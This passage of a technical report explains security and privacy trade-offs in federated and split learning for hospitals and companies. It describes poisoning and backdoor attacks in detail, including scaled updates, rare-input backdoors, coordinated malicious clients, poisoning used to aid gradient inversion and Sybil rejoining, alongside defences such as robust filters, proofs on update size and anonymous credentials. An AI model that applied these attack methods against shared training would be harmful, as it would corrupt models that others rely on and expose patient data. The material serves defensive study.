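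Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $S_c$ is the set of records in class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the step works, the server learns what a typical tumour scan looks like but little about any particular one. In tests at eight times compression, a weak penalty lowered the similarity from 0.52 to 0.37, but a stronger one left it at 0.53. Another measure of image quality did show further improvement with the stronger penalty. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy by nearly a fifth with the earlier of two cuts and by 5% to 8% with the later one.

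Compaction may make the labels easier to steal, because it gathers the records of each class into a tight group, and clustering attacks exploit such groups. *LightSplit* uses the U-shaped arrangement to keep labels private, but it treats label leakage as outside its scope and doesn't test whether compaction makes it worse.

### Testing a cut before using it

Researchers have often chosen the cut without testing what it leaks. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 study that arbitrarily chose fairly early cuts, such as the second layer of one network and the third of another. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for assessing data before a sale, tries to reconstruct images from each candidate cut and accepts the cut if their similarity to the originals is below 0.3. LightSplit would fail this test against SDAR even at its strongest compression.

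A and C would also need to test how well the cut protects the labels. C could play the attacker by using A's trained layers and a few known diagnoses to predict the rest, then compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the same scans and diagnoses. The difference would show how much A's layers had learned from C's labels. If no cut protects both sides well enough, the hospitals could cut late to protect the scans and keep some of A's layers in secret shares, as VMask does, so that A can't reuse them to predict diagnoses.

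## Should contributors be anonymous or answerable?

Secure aggregation and anonymous uploads both prevent a group from tracing a harmful update to the hospital that sent it. The group may also want to know which hospital sent each update so that it can pay for useful data, or remove a hospital's influence from the model after the hospital withdraws.

### One bad update among ten

Suppose ten clients train a model together and each update is a single number. Nine honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The tenth wants to push the model in the opposite direction. An update of −1 would have little effect after averaging, so the client multiplies it by ten and sends −10. The honest updates add up to 9, so the total is −1 and the average is −0.1, which means one client has reversed the direction of training.

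Suppose nine clients each send an update of 1 and a tenth sends −10. A server that sees each update can drop the −10 and average the rest to get 1. A server that sees only the total gets −1, which ten honest clients could also have produced by sending −0.1 each, so it can't detect the bad update or identify which client to exclude.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on image networks by planting a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify certain inputs while it works normally on everything else. In one test, one client out of 30 multiplied its update by 30 and made the model classify 7s as 1s after a single round. In another, one client out of 40 multiplied its update by 100 and made the model classify green cars as birds, also after a single round.

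### Filters that compare updates

A server that sees every update can replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values:

- The median of the ten updates is 0.95.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.95.
- Krum picks the one update that is closest to its neighbours.

For Krum, the server gives each client $m$ a score

$$s_m = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_m} \lVert g_n - g_m \rVert^2$$

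where $g_m$ is the client's update and $\mathcal{N}_m$ is the set of clients nearest to it. With ten clients and one suspected attacker, the set has seven members. A client that sent 1.0 scores 0.2 and the attacker scores about 834, so the server uses an update from near the middle.

All three filters need the separate updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clients could in principle compute a median under encryption, but Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that this is slow because the program has to take the same steps whatever the hidden numbers are. Otherwise, the steps it took would reveal something about those numbers. Even comparing two numbers is therefore relatively slow, and a median requires many comparisons for every weight in the model.

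Filters also make mistakes when the server can see everything. In the example, the trimmed mean discarded the honest 1.4 along with the −10. A hospital that treats only children might regularly look like an outlier, and the filter would then discard the data the group most needed.

Attackers can also coordinate. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), malicious clients send their updates to their own server, which adjusts the updates to look ordinary. In one test on handwritten digits, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 92.6% to 9.2%, even though the training server used a filter that tracked each client's history.

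### Proving that a hidden update is small

A client can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. In RoFL, this works as follows:

1. The server sets a limit on the length of an update, for example 1.5 times the median length that clients report.
2. Each client masks its update and sends a commitment to it. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the contents, and the client can't change them later.
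3. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update in the envelope is within the limit and reveals nothing else.
4. The server checks the proofs and adds up the masked updates.

The commitment to a number $w$ is $wG + oH$, where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve and $o$ is a random number that hides $w$. Adding two commitments gives

$$(w_1G + o_1H) + (w_2G + o_2H) = (w_1 + w_2)G + (o_1 + o_2)H$$

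This is a commitment to the sum, so the server can check the total against the individual commitments without opening any of them. To prove that a hidden number lies between 0 and 15, a client can commit to the number's four binary digits, then prove that they make up the number and that each digit $d$ satisfies $d(d-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1.

With a limit of 1.5, the attacker in the example can send nothing lower than −1.5. The average is then 0.75, so training still moves in the right direction.

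In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check each other's updates. Each client splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into secret shares and sends them to the others, who verify the proof together. The server corrects for verifiers that lie, and the clients add up only the shares of valid updates. The test for validity can be any rule written as additions and multiplications on a single update. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds per round, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

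*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares these systems with its own and with two versions of ACORN, a 2023 protocol that made the proofs smaller.

| Protocol | Message rounds, 1,000 clients | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | The group removes its update |
| RoFL | 6 | Aggregation may have to stop |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | Aggregation stops |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 | The server removes its update |
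| Armadillo | 3 | The server removes its update |

If aggregation stops whenever someone cheats, a single client can prevent the group from ever finishing. Each message round adds delay because the server has to wait for slow phones.

In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with a short key and splits the key among a committee of other clients. The server discards clients whose proofs fail. The committee then adds up its shares of the remaining keys, which lets the server decrypt the sum of the updates but no single update. In simulations with 1,000 clients, this took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

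These tests used updates of about 1,000 to 16,000 numbers, whereas Google's keyboard models have up to 10 million. The committee also had 512 members, so Armadillo in this form is no use to a group of ten companies. EIFFeL may suit them better, because its overhead grows with the square of the number of contributors, which is small for a group of ten.

### What a size limit does not catch

Lycklama and colleagues found that a limit stopped every single-round attack they tried. It also stopped an attacker who took part in every round and tried to make the model misread common inputs, such as ordinary 7s.

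The defense didn't stop attackers who targeted rare inputs over many rounds. When the attacker targeted 7s written with a bar, as many Europeans write them, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. On a harder task, with photographs of one airline's planes, it took 500 rounds. Honest clients have few such examples, so their updates don't correct the error. The attacker can also create a rare input by adding a small pattern of pixels to a common one.

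A limit also fails if the attacker controls enough clients. In the digit task, the attack on ordinary 7s succeeded more than half the time when about 27% of the clients in each round were malicious. A client that follows the training procedure but uses deliberately mislabelled data can also stay within any reasonable limit.

### Checking the computers and checking the server

Secure multiparty computation can catch a different kind of cheat, a dishonest computing party. *TrustDDL*, by Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, uses three computing parties and assumes that at most one is dishonest. The data owner splits each value into two shares in three ways, so 7 might become 2 + 5, 10 − 3 and 4 + 3. No party gets both shares of any split, but some shares go to two parties. When the parties exchange shares, each can rebuild a value in six ways. A dishonest party can corrupt only four of these, and the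 other two still agree.

Before exchanging shares, each party sends a hash of its own shares. This prevents a dishonest party from seeing the others' shares first and then choosing false ones that fit. The honest parties discard the wrong results and carry on training.

TrustDDL protects against faulty or dishonest computers but not against bad data, because it assumes that the data owner is honest. If a hospital supplies mislabelled scans, the parties will follow the protocol correctly and still train a bad model. To detect the mislabelling, they would have to run a filter such as Krum on the secret shares, which some systems do, though it is slow. An enclave could run the same filter much faster.

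Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server see the updates but make it prove that it filtered them properly. Each client scales its update to a standard length before sending it, so the −10 in the example counts as −1 in the comparison. The server checks the lengths, drops updates whose direction differs too much from the average, and publishes a proof that it followed the rule. Across the attacks they tried, the models lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes, which the researchers consider acceptable for a few organisations training a medical model.

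The proofs hide which clients the server dropped, even from the clients themselves, so that attackers can't learn how to stay just inside the threshold. But a children's hospital that the filter always rejects might never find out.

### A client that damages the model to see other clients' data

Poisoning may also threaten privacy. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, describe an attacker that is one of ten clients and aims to reconstruct the others' images. Updates from a poorly trained model tend to reveal more about the data, so the attacker tries to keep the model from improving. In each round, it sends a harmful update, such as its own gradient with every sign reversed. It then applies gradient inversion to the change in the shared model, using a network trained to generate realistic images.

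Reversing the signs reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 81% to 48% and made the reconstructions more accurate. The lowest typical pixel errors were 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the reconstructions are rough likenesses, much worse than the exact text that another client-side attack recovered in 2026. Yue and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it only sets an upper limit on the error, so the evidence that poisoning improves reconstruction comes mainly from these small tests.

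Some of the usual defences made the leak worse. Robust filters often made reconstruction easier, even when the attacker sent honest updates and only watched. This can happen with Krum because it keeps one client's update per round, so every client receives a model changed by that update alone. Noise also slowed training, which sometimes helped the attacker during the first 20 rounds. In the worst combinations, adding a defence improved the reconstructed images by 10% to 15%.

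Secure aggregation doesn't stop this attacker, who uses only the shared model, and it prevents the server from seeing which client is reversing the signs of its updates. Limiting the size of updates doesn't help either, because reversing an update's signs doesn't change its size. Making clients answerable would let the group expel someone who poisons the model, but not someone who only observes it.

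### Coming back under another name

Expelling a client achieves little if it can rejoin with a new identity, and Yue and colleagues assume that their attacker may do this.

The same trick can be used to steal a model in open decentralised training, where volunteers each run one stage. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $p$ of the machines, the network runs $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages, and the attacker rejoins at every step. If the network assigns places at random, the chance of having held every stage after $T$ steps is roughly

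$$\bigl(1 - (1 - pR)^T\bigr)^S$$

For short periods, this is close to Long and colleagues' simpler estimate, $(pRT)^S$. With one machine in 1,000, ten copies and four stages, the chance is about 2% after 50 steps and 82% after 300. Their method of changing the weights so that old and new pieces don't fit together reduces the 82% to about 0.02%. They chose this method over central identity checks, which they consider too costly at scale.

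TorMentor, an anonymous system by Fung and colleagues, makes new identities harder to create by requiring each client to solve a computational puzzle before it can contribute. It also rejects updates that make the model worse. In one test, training recovered even though half the clients were poisoning it. Fung and colleagues assume that honest clients have at least half of the computing power, so a company with a large data centre could still create many identities.

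### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential limits each client to one identity without revealing who it is. A registrar checks the client once and signs a secret number that only the client knows. In each round, the client proves that it has a signed secret and derives a pseudonym from it.

A common way to compute the pseudonym is to raise a public number for the round to the power of the client's secret. Suppose the secret is 3, the arithmetic wraps round at 23, and the public numbers for two rounds are 5 and 7. The pseudonym in the first round is $5^3 = 125$, which wraps to 10, and in the second it is $7^3 = 343$, which wraps to 21. With realistically large numbers, nobody could tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same client. But if the client submits twice in one round, both submissions carry the same pseudonym.

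*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds a way to identify repeat offenders in stages. Two servers check the hidden updates. If they reject one or find a duplicate, a committee reveals a code that links this fault to any others by the same client. A separate committee can authorise identifying the client only after a set number of faults. Other clients' submissions stay unlinkable. Checking takes only 1.86 milliseconds per submission in batches of 1,000.

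The system punishes only the faults that the servers can detect. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) admits only clients with valid credentials, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the quality of what they send. *AnoFel* (2023) goes slightly further by making clients prove at registration that they own a legitimate dataset, but a client could still train on something else later.

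### Paying contributors and removing them

Contributors can be paid for taking part and still remain anonymous. *FedPoP* (2025) lets a client prove that it helped train a model without revealing its identity or anyone else's. Nobody can link two proofs from the same client, so a payment scheme would need an extra check, such as a pseudonym, to stop the client from claiming twice.

Paying for useful data is harder. The obvious way to value hospital B's contribution is to compare the models trained with and without B. In the earlier example with updates of 4, 7 and 1, the total is 12 with B and 5 without. The difference, 7, is B's update, so anyone who can make this comparison from the totals can also attack B's data. The hospitals could avoid this by calculating the value inside an enclave or on secret shares and releasing only a score.

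Deletion presents a similar choice. If B withdraws, the others can retrain from scratch without it, and nobody needs to know what B sent. This is private but takes a lot of computation. To undo the damage from malicious clients, Shaaban and colleagues have the server keep each client's past updates and use them to estimate what the model would have been without the attack. This used at least 20 times less computation than retraining.

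A group might adapt that method for a hospital that withdraws, but an estimate wouldn't prove that the hospital's influence was gone. The stored updates would also be a valuable target for anyone trying to reconstruct patient records.

### Millions of phones and ten companies

Anonymity makes more sense for phones. A round of Google's keyboard training uses 6,500 devices, so if every update stays within a size limit, one phone can move the average by at most 1/6,500 of that limit. Nobody can sign a contract with each owner or investigate each odd update. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a patient attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be chosen often enough, which could mean hundreds of thousands of phones. A size limit, a credential for each device and differential privacy therefore address most of the risk without identifying anyone.

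When ten companies train a model together, each supplies a tenth of the average and takes part in every round. Attacks on rare inputs, carried out over many rounds, succeed under these conditions. Hiding the companies' names would also gain little, since they have signed a contract with each other. They need to hide the content of each update and which company supplied a given record.

Each company could sign a commitment to its update in every round and agree that an independent auditor may open the commitments if something goes wrong. The updates would stay hidden in normal use, but a company couldn't later deny what it had sent. The auditor could find a scaled-up update this way, but would also need the right to inspect a company's records to find mislabelled data.

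Open networks of volunteers are harder to protect than networks of phones or companies. Volunteers sign no contracts, and one participant may run many machines. Credentials would help, but somebody would have to check identities at registration, and many volunteers may not want a central authority to do that. Changing the weights makes it harder for a volunteer who keeps rejoining to steal the model, but they can still send harmful gradients under each new name.
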